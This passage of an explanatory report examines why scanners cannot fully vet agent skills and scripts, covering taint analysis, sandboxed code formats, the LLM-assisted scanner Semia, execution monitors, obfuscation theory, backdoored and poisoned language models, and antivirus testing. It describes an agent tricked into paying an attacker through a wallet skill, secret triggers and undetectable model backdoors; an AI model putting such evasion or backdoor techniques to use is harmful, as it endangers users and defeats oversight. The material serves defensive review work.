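settings["currency"] = "EUR"
currency = settings["currency"]
address = "https://rates.example/latest?to=" + currency
rates = fetch(address)
```

The only thing this script sends is a request for euro exchange rates. A simple taint analysis that gives each variable one label will still reject it:

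| Line | What happens in a real run | What the analysis records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `settings` is empty | `settings` is clean |
| 2 | The key goes into `settings` | `settings` is tainted |
| 3 | "EUR" goes into `settings` as well | `settings` stays tainted, because the key is still in it |
| 4 | `currency` becomes "EUR" | `currency` is tainted, because it came from `settings` |
| 5 | `address` ends in "EUR" | `address` is tainted |
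| 6 | The script requests the address | Tainted data reaches a sink, so the analysis rejects the script |

An analysis that kept a separate label for each entry in `settings` would accept these six lines. But if line 4 read the entry's name from a file, even this analysis would have to assume that the name might be "key". Programmers can keep refining the analysis, which usually makes it slower, but they can never remove every false alarm.

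Simple taint analysis can also miss a leak, because a script can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, a script could request one web page if a secret key begins with "a" and another if it doesn't. Neither address contains any part of the key, but the website's owner learns whether it begins with "a". To catch every leak of this kind, an analysis has to taint everything that depends on a test of the key, which produces many more false alarms.

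### What breaks the guarantee in practice

A sound analysis has to account for every action a program could take, and some language features make this very difficult. The clearest case is dynamic evaluation, such as Python's `eval` and `exec`. If a script downloads text and runs it as code, the analyser has no access to that code. While running, a Python script can also choose a function or library by a name it computes, or replace one function with another.

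Native code causes a similar problem. Many Python libraries run their most intensive computations in compiled machine code, so a Python analyser can identify the call but not what the compiled code does. Shell commands also limit the analysis, because a script can start any program installed on the computer.

When the analyser encounters such a feature, it can assume that anything might happen. It then remains sound but rejects nearly every program that uses the feature, including many harmless ones. Or it can assume that nothing relevant happens, which makes the tool usable but means that "no violation found" is no longer a guarantee. Benjamin Livshits and colleagues argued in 2015 that practically every realistic tool for analysing whole programs deliberately makes the second assumption for some features, and they called such tools "soundy".

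Prose instructions are an extreme case of dynamic evaluation, because a language model turns them into actions at run time. A sound analysis of "tidy up afterwards" would have to allow for every action the host program lets the agent take. If the agent has full access to its user's computer, those actions include sending the credentials file, so the analysis would reject the invoice skill and nearly every other skill written in prose.

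### Languages designed for checking

Sound analysis works better when programmers have to write code that the checker can analyze. Several platforms that run code from strangers accept only programs in a restricted form, without the features that make checking hard.

Java programs are usually distributed as *bytecode*, simple instructions for an imaginary machine. Before running code from an untrusted source, the Java system checks what type of value each instruction will receive along every path through the code. It rejects a program that could, for example, treat a number as an object's memory address. This is a form of abstract interpretation with types as the descriptions. An accepted program cannot corrupt the host system's memory, but it could still send a file, because the check does not cover what the program is for.

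The Linux kernel can run small programs that users load into it, for example to filter network traffic. These programs use a restricted instruction set called eBPF, and a verifier checks each one before it runs. The verifier follows the program's possible paths, tracks the range of numbers each variable could hold, and rejects the program if it might read memory it should not. It also rejects programs with loops it cannot show will end, and programs that take more than about a million instructions to analyse. Rejecting these difficult cases avoids the halting problem, but it means programmers often have to rewrite safe code until the verifier accepts it.

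Even when the theory behind a verifier is sound, its guarantee also depends on its code being correct. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited a bug in how the eBPF verifier tracked ranges of numbers and gained full control of a Linux machine.

Google's Native Client, introduced in 2009, applied the same approach to machine code in web browsers. Machine code is hard to check partly because a program can jump into the middle of an instruction and execute code that does not appear in the listing. Native Client accepted only programs that jumped to approved positions, did not modify their own code and made all requests to the operating system through a trusted intermediary. A short checking program could confirm all this by reading the code. Google later replaced Native Client with WebAssembly, a newer format that several browser makers designed together.

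WebAssembly comes closest to answering Q2. A WebAssembly module can affect the outside world only through functions that its host supplies, and it must list these functions as *imports*. If the list contains no function that can send data, and the host works correctly, the module cannot send the credentials file on any date or for any folder. A reviewer can establish this by reading the list, without analysing what the code does. A module that does import a network function is as hard to analyse as before.

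With *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, a program's author supplies a formal proof that the program obeys a published rule, such as "never reads memory outside this area". The recipient's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks the proof step by step. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof can take great ingenuity. The recipient does not have to trust the author, and if somebody alters the program, the proof either fails or shows that the altered program also obeys the rule. Like any sound method, proof-carrying code rejects some safe programs.

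### How much of a skill would fit

The invoice script could run in WebAssembly. It needs to read files from one folder and write rows to one spreadsheet, so a host could supply functions for only those two jobs. The author could rewrite the script in a language that compiles to WebAssembly, or run it on a Python interpreter already compiled to WebAssembly. The script could not then read or send the credentials file.

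Proof-carrying code would not work for the rest of the skill, which consists of instructions in English. A proof about what an instruction does needs an exact definition of the instruction's meaning, and an instruction like "tidy up" doesn't have one.

Other skills also mix instructions with code, or contain less code. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found step-by-step instructions in 49.2% of the SKILL.md files it studied and rules for the agent in 39.1%, but commands in only 15.1%. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes workflows that combine plain-language actions, commands embedded in the document and references to scripts written in several dynamic languages. A registry that accepted only verifiable code would have to refuse most of these skills or leave their instructions unchecked. It could still reduce the reviewer's work, because a reviewer who knows that the script is confined only needs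 to worry about what the agent does with its other tools.

### Turning prose into facts

Wen and colleagues tried to extend taint analysis to the English part of a skill. One skill they examined, clawnads, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions require the operator's approval for payments to outside wallets but let transfers between agents go through immediately. An attacker can send the agent a message asking for $500 "to my agent account", and the agent may treat this as a transfer between agents and pay. VirusTotal rated the skill benign. When a language model reviewed the text directly, it flagged the missing approval in one run but accepted the arrangement as intentional in another.

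Wen and colleagues' tool, Semia, uses a language model only to translate the skill, and leaves the verdict to fixed rules. It works in four steps:

1. Semia joins the skill's Markdown files into one document and divides it into units such as paragraphs and lists.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a list of facts about the document. The facts record which actions the skill describes, what triggers them, where data goes, which steps need approval, and what the skill promises not to do.
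3. An ordinary program checks that every name in the list has a definition and every piece of data has an origin. Semia also turns the facts back into English and measures how much of the original document this covers. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to five times.
4. Eleven rules search the accepted facts for dangerous patterns, without using the language model. For each problem found, Semia shows the path that leads to it.

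Wen and colleagues illustrate the translation with a skill that fetches the dollar-euro rate from an external feed and signs a transaction that uses it. The facts record a network read from an untrusted source, a write to a blockchain, and a value that passes from the read to the write. Taint analysis is used to find this kind of flow from untrusted data to an irreversible action.

Like the analysis of the six-line script, Semia overestimates where data can go. It assumes that every input to an operation may influence every output, and that the result of any action can reach any other action, because all earlier results sit together in the model's context window. Semia thus treats the context window like the variable `settings`, which became tainted as a whole once it held the key. The second assumption is fairly realistic for an agent, since the model can read everything in its context.

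### What Semia found and what it can guarantee

Semia processed all 13,728 skills that Wen and colleagues had collected, mainly from the OpenClaw ecosystem, and reported at least one critical risk in more than half of them. Most of its rules look for honest skills that an outsider could exploit, for example by emailing instructions to the agent. Only four look for signs of a malicious author, so the result does not mean that half the skills were malicious.

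To measure accuracy, two of the researchers read 541 of the skills without seeing Semia's results and judged 301 of them risky. The scanners compared as follows:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 13.6% | 89.1% |
| ClawScan | 52.6% | 73.2% |
| Semia | 97.7% | 84.5% |

The comparison favours Semia, because the researchers labelled the skills using the same eleven categories Semia's rules search for. VirusTotal looks for known malware, but 278 of the 301 risky skills were in the set because they allowed a powerful action without human approval. ClawScan's figures cover only the 524 skills it had already scanned.

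Semia also flagged 54 of the 240 clean skills, so its specificity was 77.5%. It flagged 46 of these for lacking an approval step that the researchers thought unnecessary, such as one before adding an event to a calendar. The disagreement in these cases was about which actions are serious enough to need a person's consent, not about the data flow.

Translating the skills into facts accounts for much of the accuracy. When the same language model judged the skills directly, its F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and precision) was 70.7%. With the facts and rules it scored 86.6%, and with repeated attempts at the translation, 90.6%.

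Semia also found 17 previously unreported critical vulnerabilities that both VirusTotal and ClawScan had missed. OpenClaw's maintainers confirmed all of them. One was in a shell safety skill described as not executing any commands, although its installation scripts ran several. Semia records four kinds of promise (read-only, local-only, no network, no execution) and compares them with the actions in its list of facts. This comparison answers a small part of Q5 for skills with such a promise.

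Semia's fixed rules always give the same verdict on the same list of facts, but nothing guarantees that the list describes the skill correctly. Semia checks whether the facts are consistent and whether they cover the document, but a wrong fact about a paragraph could pass both checks. The project's page, RiemaLabs' *Semia* (2026), states that a report includes only facts that have passed a check and rest on evidence from the skill. This requirement protects users better from invented findings than from missing ones.

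The most serious omissions are of risky actions. If the model overlooks a payment, the risk disappears from the analysis, whereas overlooking an approval step causes a false alarm that a person can dismiss. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could word a skill so that the model leaves out facts without the checks noticing. Semia also failed to trace some risks through calls to outside services whose details it had not loaded. It missed seven of the 301 risky skills, so a clean result is good evidence of safety but not a guarantee. Few authors in the sample were trying to deceive Semia, so it may miss more skills written by determined attackers.

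Semia also does not establish that an approval step will work. It can report that a skill contains no instruction to ask the user before paying, but when the instruction is there, the agent may still ignore or misread it. Wen and colleagues do not analyze whether agents follow such instructions.

### Enforcing a rule without predicting the program

A mechanism that acts while the program runs can enforce an approval step. Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing a security rule. *Static analysis* accepts or rejects a program before it runs. An *execution monitor* watches the program as it runs and intervenes when it is about to break the rule. *Program rewriting* changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the rule. If the program already obeyed the rule, the rewritten version is equivalent to the original.

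Under one formal definition, static analysis must give the right answer for every program in finite time, so the rules it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. This definition includes time-limited simulation, even though that runs the program, provided the simulation always ends with a yes or a no. For example, a checker can decide whether a program always stops within 100 steps by simulating it on every possible input of 100 symbols, since the program cannot read more than that in 100 steps. The definition therefore covers some sandbox tests as well as review by reading, and running a skill in a sandbox for ten minutes does not by itself escape the limits on static analysis.

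Their main example is the rule that a program must never write to the *boot sector*, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. Whether a program obeys this rule is undecidable for the same reason as Q2. A monitor can still enforce the rule by stopping the program just before it writes there, and a rewriter can do so by inserting a check before every step.

| Rule | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriting |
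|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| It behaves as it would if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| It stops on at least one input | No | No | No |

"No" here means that the method cannot enforce exactly this rule for all programs, though it may be able to enforce a stricter one. For the secret file, a rewriter can change the program so that the file never appears when the program lists the folder. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the rewriter works without determining which kind of program it has.

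A monitor cannot always tell whether a program leaks information, because it sees only one run at a time and the answer can depend on what the program would have done with a different secret. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, rules whose violations happen at a definite point in a run. A monitor can therefore prevent such a leak only by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless behaviour.

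Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a file. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file. Applied to the agent that uses the invoice skill, it would prevent the credentials file from leaving the computer by this route. It would also stop the agent from requesting the page of expense categories after opening an invoice, because requesting a page involves sending a message. The skill would work again if its author moved the request to the beginning.

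Monitors also have practical drawbacks. Hamlen and colleagues point out that they usually slow programs down and may detect a violation only after the program has done part of its work, which somebody then has to undo. A static check finds the problem before the program runs. A registry can also run a static check itself, while a monitor has to be wherever the agent runs, such as on the user's computer.

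A monitor is useful for agents because it works the same way whether a script or a sentence in SKILL.md leads to an action. It can require the user's approval for every payment by the clawnads wallet, however the model interprets the exemption for other agents. But somebody has to specify in advance which actions need approval. A monitor can require approval for every deletion during the invoice job, but it cannot enforce "delete only files that the user does not want" (Q4) without a list of those files.

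## What obfuscation theory adds

Shell commands, `eval` and the other features that defeat analysers are common in legitimate scripts. An author can also make a script hard to analyse on purpose through *obfuscation*, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand.

Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but most scripts finish, so the theorem does not show how well obfuscation can work. If a script always finishes and everything it reads fits in n bits, a reviewer can decide Q2 by trying all 2^n possible inputs, but that is far too slow. The reviewer needs to know whether reading the code can give the answer faster. Cryptographers usually call a method *efficient* if its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

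### The virtual black box

Imagine a program sealed in a box. A tester can type in inputs and see the outputs, but cannot look inside. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which they first presented in 2001, asked whether an obfuscator could make the code of any program as uninformative as such a box. They worked mainly with *circuits*, which are programs that take an input of fixed length and always finish. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into a new circuit O(C), and has to meet three conditions:

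1. O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. The size of O(C) is at most some fixed power of the size of C.
3. Whatever an efficient reader can work out from O(C), an efficient tester could also work out by only running C.

The third condition is the *virtual black-box property*. Barak and colleagues used a weak version, in which the reader A only has to output one bit, such as a guess at whether C has some property. For every efficient reader A there must be an efficient tester S such that, for every circuit C,

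|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here |C| is the size of C, and S^C means that S can run C on inputs of its choice. The function α shrinks faster than 1/|C|^k for every fixed k, so for large circuits the reader and the tester do almost equally well. If an obfuscator like this worked on every circuit, anyone could publish code that was no easier to review by reading than by running.

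### Why no obfuscator works on every program

Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. The proof starts with two random strings of k bits, α and β (this α is unrelated to the function above), and three small programs:

- C returns β when its input is α, and a row of zeros for every other input.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on α for a limited number of steps, and returns 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it returns 0.
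- Z returns a row of zeros for every input.

Suppose a tester has two sealed boxes. The second contains D, and the first contains either C or Z. To find out which, the tester must type α into the first box or give D a program that returns β on α. The tester knows neither string, so the chance of succeeding in any reasonable number of attempts is tiny, on the order of 1 in 2^k.

A reader who has the code of both programs can give the first program to D as input. If the first program is C, D returns 1. If it is Z, D returns 0, except in the unlikely case that β is all zeros. Scrambling the code makes no difference, because a scrambled C still returns β on α and a scrambled D still checks for this. The reader therefore learns something the tester cannot, so condition 3 fails.

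Barak and colleagues combined the two into a single program that behaves like C if the first bit of its input is 0 and like D if it is 1. For circuits, they had to change D, because the obfuscated C may be too long to fit into D's fixed-length input. The changed D outputs α in encrypted form and lets the reader compute on the encrypted bits, one operation at a time, without learning α from them.

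The result still holds under looser definitions of obfuscation, such as those that give the obfuscator unlimited time or let O(C) occasionally give a wrong output. If *one-way functions* exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), a reader can recover the complete original source of some programs from any equivalent version, even though a tester cannot efficiently learn one particular bit of that source.

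### A Rice's theorem for efficient algorithms

Reading is never worse than testing, because a reader can also run the code. Barak and colleagues asked whether reading is ever better for deciding a semantic property.

Efficient algorithms can decide some non-trivial semantic properties of circuits. For example, anybody can decide whether a circuit returns 0 when the input is all zeros by running it once, without reading its code. Rice's theorem therefore can't be adapted to circuits by saying that no efficient algorithm can decide any such property. Barak and colleagues instead conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property from a circuit's code, another can decide it by only running the circuit and knowing its size.

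The paper neither proves nor refutes this, but it does refute a more general version, in which the algorithm has to be right only about circuits from a certain set and may return anything for the rest. If one-way functions exist, the programs whose source always leaks are a counterexample, because a reader of their code can efficiently find a bit that a tester, who can only run them, can't.

The original conjecture is now called the Black-Box Hypothesis, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. The connection is through *circuit satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a circuit returns 1 on at least one input. A tester cannot efficiently distinguish a circuit that returns 1 on a single random input from one that never does. If P = NP, a reader could do so quickly from the code, and the hypothesis would be false. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets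 and colleagues (2017) conjecture the converse, that the hypothesis fails only if circuit satisfiability is easy. They proved that certain kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would make solving circuit satisfiability much easier than trying every input.

For a script with bounded input, Q2 (whether some input makes the script send the file) is a circuit satisfiability question. Nobody knows a fast method that works on every circuit. We can infer little from this about ordinary scripts, which people write to be understood, but it doesn't settle how much a determined author could hide.

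### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, the *indistinguishability obfuscator* (iO), which their proof does not rule out. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell their obfuscated versions apart. So if there are ten ways to write a function at the same size, the obfuscated version does not reveal which one the author used.

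An obfuscator with unlimited time could achieve this by listing all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and returning the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits would then give identical results, but achieving this efficiently is hard.

An efficient iO hides as much as any other obfuscator could. Let R be any other obfuscator. R(C) computes the same function as C, so if C is padded with useless operations to the same length as R(C), applying iO to each must give results that look alike. Anyone who has R(C) could apply iO to it, so iO(R(C)) reveals nothing beyond what R(C) does. Because the two results look alike, applying iO to the padded C reveals nothing more either. But if every version of a program reveals its source, as in the impossibility proof, then the iO version does too.

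For years cryptographers could build iO only from new and poorly understood assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, replaced these with four better-studied ones. As Jain and colleagues describe the construction, it is secure if these problems are hard:

- *Learning with errors*: solving a large system of equations when every equation is slightly off.
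- *Learning parity with noise*: solving a similar system when most equations are exact but some are wrong.
- Distinguishing the output of a certain very simple random-number generator from true randomness.
- A Diffie–Hellman problem, which belongs to a family that cryptographers have long used for exchanging secret keys, in certain mathematical groups.

The problems have to be *subexponentially* hard, which means that they must resist attackers with considerably more time than "efficient" usually allows.

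Indistinguishability obfuscation makes programs enormously larger and slower. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into one of roughly size s^10.92, and later improvements reduced this to s^5. With s = 1,000, s^5 is still a million billion. Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed the result of Jain and colleagues as theory but gave the running time as several days for fairly simple calculations.

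Researchers have made progress since then, though iO is still unusable. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025; revised June 2026) estimates that its method makes one major step at least 2^118 times faster. That step now takes less than 10^-31 percent of the estimated time needed to run the obfuscated program. Even if the step took a billionth of a second, the whole run would take more than 30 quadrillion years.

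Researchers have obfuscated toy circuits. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If those are 4 input bits, a reviewer could learn everything the circuit does by running it on all sixteen possible inputs. The Ethereum Foundation team behind this work planned to reach 64 bits in the third quarter of 2026, according to PSE's *Machina iO* roadmap, which the team listed as 10% complete.

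Registries therefore don't need to worry about iO in uploads yet, and a 50-gigabyte script in a skill would be easy to notice anyway. Malware authors use cruder methods, such as packing, which have no proof of security but can still hamper antivirus tools.

### Hiding a single value

The impossibility result means that no tool can hide everything about every program, but this should give reviewers little reassurance. An attacker only needs to hide one fact about one program, and can choose a program that makes this easy. Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample "somewhat contrived", since it depends on a program that can examine its other half.

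The simplest program that authors can provably hide is a *point function*, which compares its input with a secret value and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. C in the impossibility proof is nearly a point function, and its secret can be recovered only because D comes with it. Barak and colleagues note that cryptographers had proposed ways to hide point functions before 2001. These methods do not depend on iO and take far less computation. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) also gives a theoretical route through iO, deriving point-function obfuscation from subexponentially secure iO and one-way functions that never give the same output for two different inputs.

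If a script misbehaves only when it receives the secret value, that value is a trigger. No algorithm can find triggers in every program, but here the difficulty is more specific. The trigger is in the script, in the sense that the script recognises it, and a reader who wants to know what it is can do no better than guess. If the value is a random string of n bits, q different guesses will find it with probability q/2^n. The reader's chances depend on the number of possible values:

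| Secret value | Possible values | Time to try all of them at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| A date in a known century | About 36,500 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| Eight lower-case letters | About 209 billion | Three and a half minutes |
| A random 64-bit string | About 1.8 × 10^19 | About 585 years |
| A random 128-bit string | About 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Once a reviewer has found the comparison, they can therefore easily recover by search any trigger that depends on an ordinary event, such as a date or a common word. Search can't practically recover a long random value, and sandbox testing doesn't help, because the tester has to guess the same value. But such a value will almost never appear in someone's invoices by accident, so the attacker has to deliver it, for example in an invoice sent to a particular victim.

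The proof shows only that the secret value stays hidden. A reviewer can still see that the script compares its input with something unexplained, and perhaps that it sends a file if the comparison succeeds. This would be enough to reject the invoice script, which has no reason to do either. It would be harder to reject a script that checks passwords or licence keys as part of its job, because a legitimate version might contain a very similar comparison.

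### Backdoors in model weights

An extension could include a small machine-learning model, such as one that recognises suppliers' names on scanned invoices. The model consists largely of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave on inputs that carry a secret mark and work normally on the rest.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about backdoors. One applies to any model and assumes only that secure *digital signatures* exist, which are codes that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid signature and behaves differently from the original model only if it finds one. A tester who can only run the model cannot efficiently find an input on which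 the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Somebody who reads the model's description might still notice the signature check.

The other result also covers readers, but only for particular training methods. In *random-feature learning*, the trainer fills the model's first layer with random numbers and trains only what comes after it. A dishonest trainer can follow the prescribed method, use the prescribed data, and tamper only with the random numbers. An efficient reader who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data still cannot distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. For random Fourier features, one version of this method, the proof assumes that a continuous form of learning with errors is hard. For simple networks with one hidden layer, it assumes that *sparse PCA* is hard. This is the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy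 data when the pattern involves only a few of the variables.

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find backdoors in all classifiers. Their theorem about readers of a model's weights does not cover large language models, and clumsier backdoors may be easy to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common kind of backdoor cannot have this protection. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker adds examples to the training data that teach the model to misbehave on marked inputs. Suppose the model can learn the secret rule for recognising marked inputs only from the labels on these examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If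 the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When Kaneko chose a secret that made learning the rule a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

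This is little help to a registry that receives a model from a stranger. The defender in Kaneko's theorem already has examples of marked inputs, which nobody reviewing a new upload would have. The theorem is also about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. A stranger who uploads weights can also tamper with them directly or choose the random numbers, as in the attacks by Goldwasser and colleagues, which Kaneko's result does not rule out.

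In later work, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, if the model's intended task has a simple enough mathematical form.

Programs that screen a model's input face a related limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves that if there are puzzles that nobody can solve in less than a set time, then for some language models no filter can tell all harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

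### Refusing code that nobody can read

A registry can refuse any code that reviewers cannot read, just as ClawHub refuses compiled Python files. The Chrome Web Store has done this since October 2018. Under Google's *Code Readability Requirements*, "Developers must not obfuscate code or conceal functionality of their extension." The rule also covers code that the extension downloads.

When Google banned obfuscated code in Chrome extensions, it said that more than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it blocked contained such code, according to ITPro's *Google to lock down Chrome extensions*. The ban therefore covered most of the bad extensions Google was catching. Most obfuscated extensions may not have been bad, however, since that also depends on how many honest developers obfuscated their code. The remaining bad extensions, fewer than 30%, had no obfuscated code and would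 have passed this check.

Deciding what counts as obfuscated code is difficult. Web developers routinely *minify* their code, shrinking it so that it loads faster. Minified code is unpleasant to read, but as The Register (2018) pointed out, developers do not usually minify code to disguise it. Google therefore explicitly permits removing spaces, line breaks and comments, shortening variable and function names, and combining files. The published rule does not set a readability score, so someone has to judge the cases it doesn't mention.

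In June 2025, for example, Jagadeesh Ch asked in *Question about Chrome Extension file naming and source maps* whether an extension could use random file names and leave out source maps, which link minified code to the original. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, answered that both were acceptable. He considered them forms of minification, which is common in the store and "something our team is prepared to handle".

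Ordinary minified code is therefore still allowed, which makes reviewers' work harder. A formatting program can restore the line breaks, but not the comments and meaningful names. Developers who want to protect their work have a different problem. In *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, Ilia P (2023) complained that competitors could copy readable code and suggested that Google obfuscate extensions after reviewing them. Google's reviewers could then still read the code, but users and outside researchers could not.

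Skill authors would lose less from such a ban. Minifying a forty-line script that runs on the user's own computer has almost no benefit, so a registry could refuse minified scripts too and would not need Google's distinction between minified and obfuscated code.

A secret comparison value could get past all these bans, since the code around it can be short, tidy and well commented. Google's rule against concealing functionality would cover it, but only if a reviewer noticed the value and asked what it was for. Honest scripts also contain long strings that mean nothing to a reader, such as the hash of a file they are about to download. A registry could require authors to explain every such string, but this would mean more work and some wrongful rejections.

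A registry cannot demand a readable version of model weights, because none exists. It can refuse the weights, or ask for the training data and method and retrain the model with its own random numbers. Retraining would defeat an attack that relies on tampering with the random numbers used in training, but the registry would have to pay for the training and check the data for poisoned examples.

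## What decades of antivirus testing show

Antivirus companies have been checking strangers' programs for malware since the late 1980s, so there is much more evidence about their scanners than about scanners for skills. Laboratories report that products stop more than 99% of malware, while researchers who followed fifty people's laptops found that the antivirus product had missed threats on ten of them. These findings can both be true because the studies used different samples and defined success differently.

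### Laboratory tests on known malware

In the usual laboratory test, testers collect malware and count how many samples each product stops. The *Malware Protection Test* (2026) from AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, covered 20 consumer products and 10,000 samples in March 2026. Each product scanned the files offline and then online, where it could look them up on its maker's servers. The testers then ran every sample the product had not flagged. They counted a miss if the product did not prevent or undo all the sample's changes to the computer within a set time.

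| Stage | Average product | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by scanning offline | 91.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% |
| Flagged by scanning online | 96.8% | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| Stopped, including after the sample started | 99.79% | 99.09% | 99.98% |

Only the first two rows are close to static review. After scanning online, the average product had missed 320 of the 10,000 samples. Running the samples reduced the number missed to 21, so watching the programs' behaviour stopped roughly 93% of what scanning had let through.

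A product can also raise its detection rate by flagging more files of every kind, so the laboratory scans and runs clean files as well. The products averaged 14 false alarms. Kaspersky had 2 and Panda had 54, and Panda also had the lowest detection rate in both scans. F-Secure and TotalAV stopped the most malware but received a lower award than ten other products because each had 19 false alarms.

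The choice of samples affects all these figures. AV-Comparatives looked for recent malware common enough to endanger many users, and it stopped collecting in early February, so vendors had about four weeks to learn about even the newest sample. The laboratory also dropped some older samples that every product had detected, which made the test harder.

AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025) reports a test of 15 products against 401 samples found on web servers. The products blocked 100% of the samples on average, but only 61% before the samples started running. The samples may have been fresher than those in the Austrian test, which would make them harder to recognise by scanning.

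### Tests with frozen scanners

A *retrospective test* prevents vendors from studying the samples beforehand. The testers stop updating the products on a set date, collect malware that appears later, and see how much of it the outdated products recognise. These products have no entries for the new files, so they have to rely on general rules, resemblance to older malware, or behaviour.

Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) describes a test of 16 products on more than 23,000 samples from one week in August. Eight products earned the highest ranking. That test measured scanning, but in later years AV-Comparatives also ran the samples. Its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) tested products with their updates frozen on 1 March of that year, and its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) used updates frozen on 7 March.

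The newest test listed in AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015. One likely reason is that testers can freeze the software on a computer but not the vendor's servers, so these tests had to leave out cloud features. That omission matters a lot for products such as McAfee, which flagged 86.1% of the samples offline and 99.2% online in the March 2026 test. An offline test would be a poor measure of the protection most of its customers get.

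In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues used two commercial protection tools to make 120 new versions of four known ransomware programs. They checked that each version still worked, then submitted them all daily for about three months to the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. More engines recognised the files on the last day than on the first. By the end, three quarters of the 65 engines recognised nearly all the samples made with one tool, but only a quarter did so for the other. Malware that isn't derived from a known program would presumably be harder to detect.

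A registry's scanner is often in a similar position because it may be checking a skill uploaded a minute ago, whereas the laboratory samples had been circulating for a month.

### Rewritten and packed programs

In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda took three well-known email worms that four commercial scanners all recognised. They automatically rewrote the worms' code to make it harder to analyse without changing what it did. Kaspersky and Ikarus then recognised none of the worms, while McAfee and AntiVir each recognised two. McAfee's successes depended on a few bytes in the file's data section. When the researchers overwrote those bytes, McAfee no longer recognised even the original worms.

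They also tried a research tool that looked for behaviour, in this case a program copying itself to another place on the disk. It found all three original worms but missed all three rewritten ones, because it could no longer work out which system functions the code called.

Three worms are a small sample, and the commercial scanners of 2007 relied mainly on matching patterns. The experiment does show that an attacker loses little by rewriting a program. When the researchers rewrote 774 ordinary Linux programs in the same way, only 11 crashed, though programs that compute heavily took about 50% longer to run. Moser and colleagues concluded that scanners should also run programs, since most such disguises stop working once the code executes.

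If a scanner instead treated every disguised program as malicious, it would flag many harmless ones. A *packer*, for example, compresses or encrypts a program, which then unpacks itself when it starts. Malware authors use packers to avoid scanners, and honest companies use them to protect their code from copying. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that in one security vendor's data from customers, about 75% of malicious programs were packed, as were up to half of the harmless ones.

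Suppose 1% of programs are malicious. A scanner that flagged every packed program would catch 75% of the malware, but because half of the harmless programs are also packed, only about one in 67 flagged programs would be malicious.

Researchers trained classifiers on static features of 392,168 programs. When the training data contained packed malware and unpacked harmless programs, the classifier mostly learned to recognise packing. When it contained malicious and harmless programs packed with the same tools, the classifier made relatively few mistakes, which surprised the researchers. Packers evidently leave some useful traces of the original program, though these traces often have little to do with what the program does.

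This success did not extend to unfamiliar packers. The researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on programs packed with it. For three of the packers, it wrongly flagged 44%, 47% and 83% of the harmless programs. A classifier trained on all the packers in the laboratory collection still missed 42% of packed malware from outside the laboratory. With a packer that encrypted the whole program, the classifier could not tell malicious and harmless programs apart at all.

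Commercial engines made the same mistake. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs that come with Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. At least five of the six engines that used machine learning on static features alone flagged 553.

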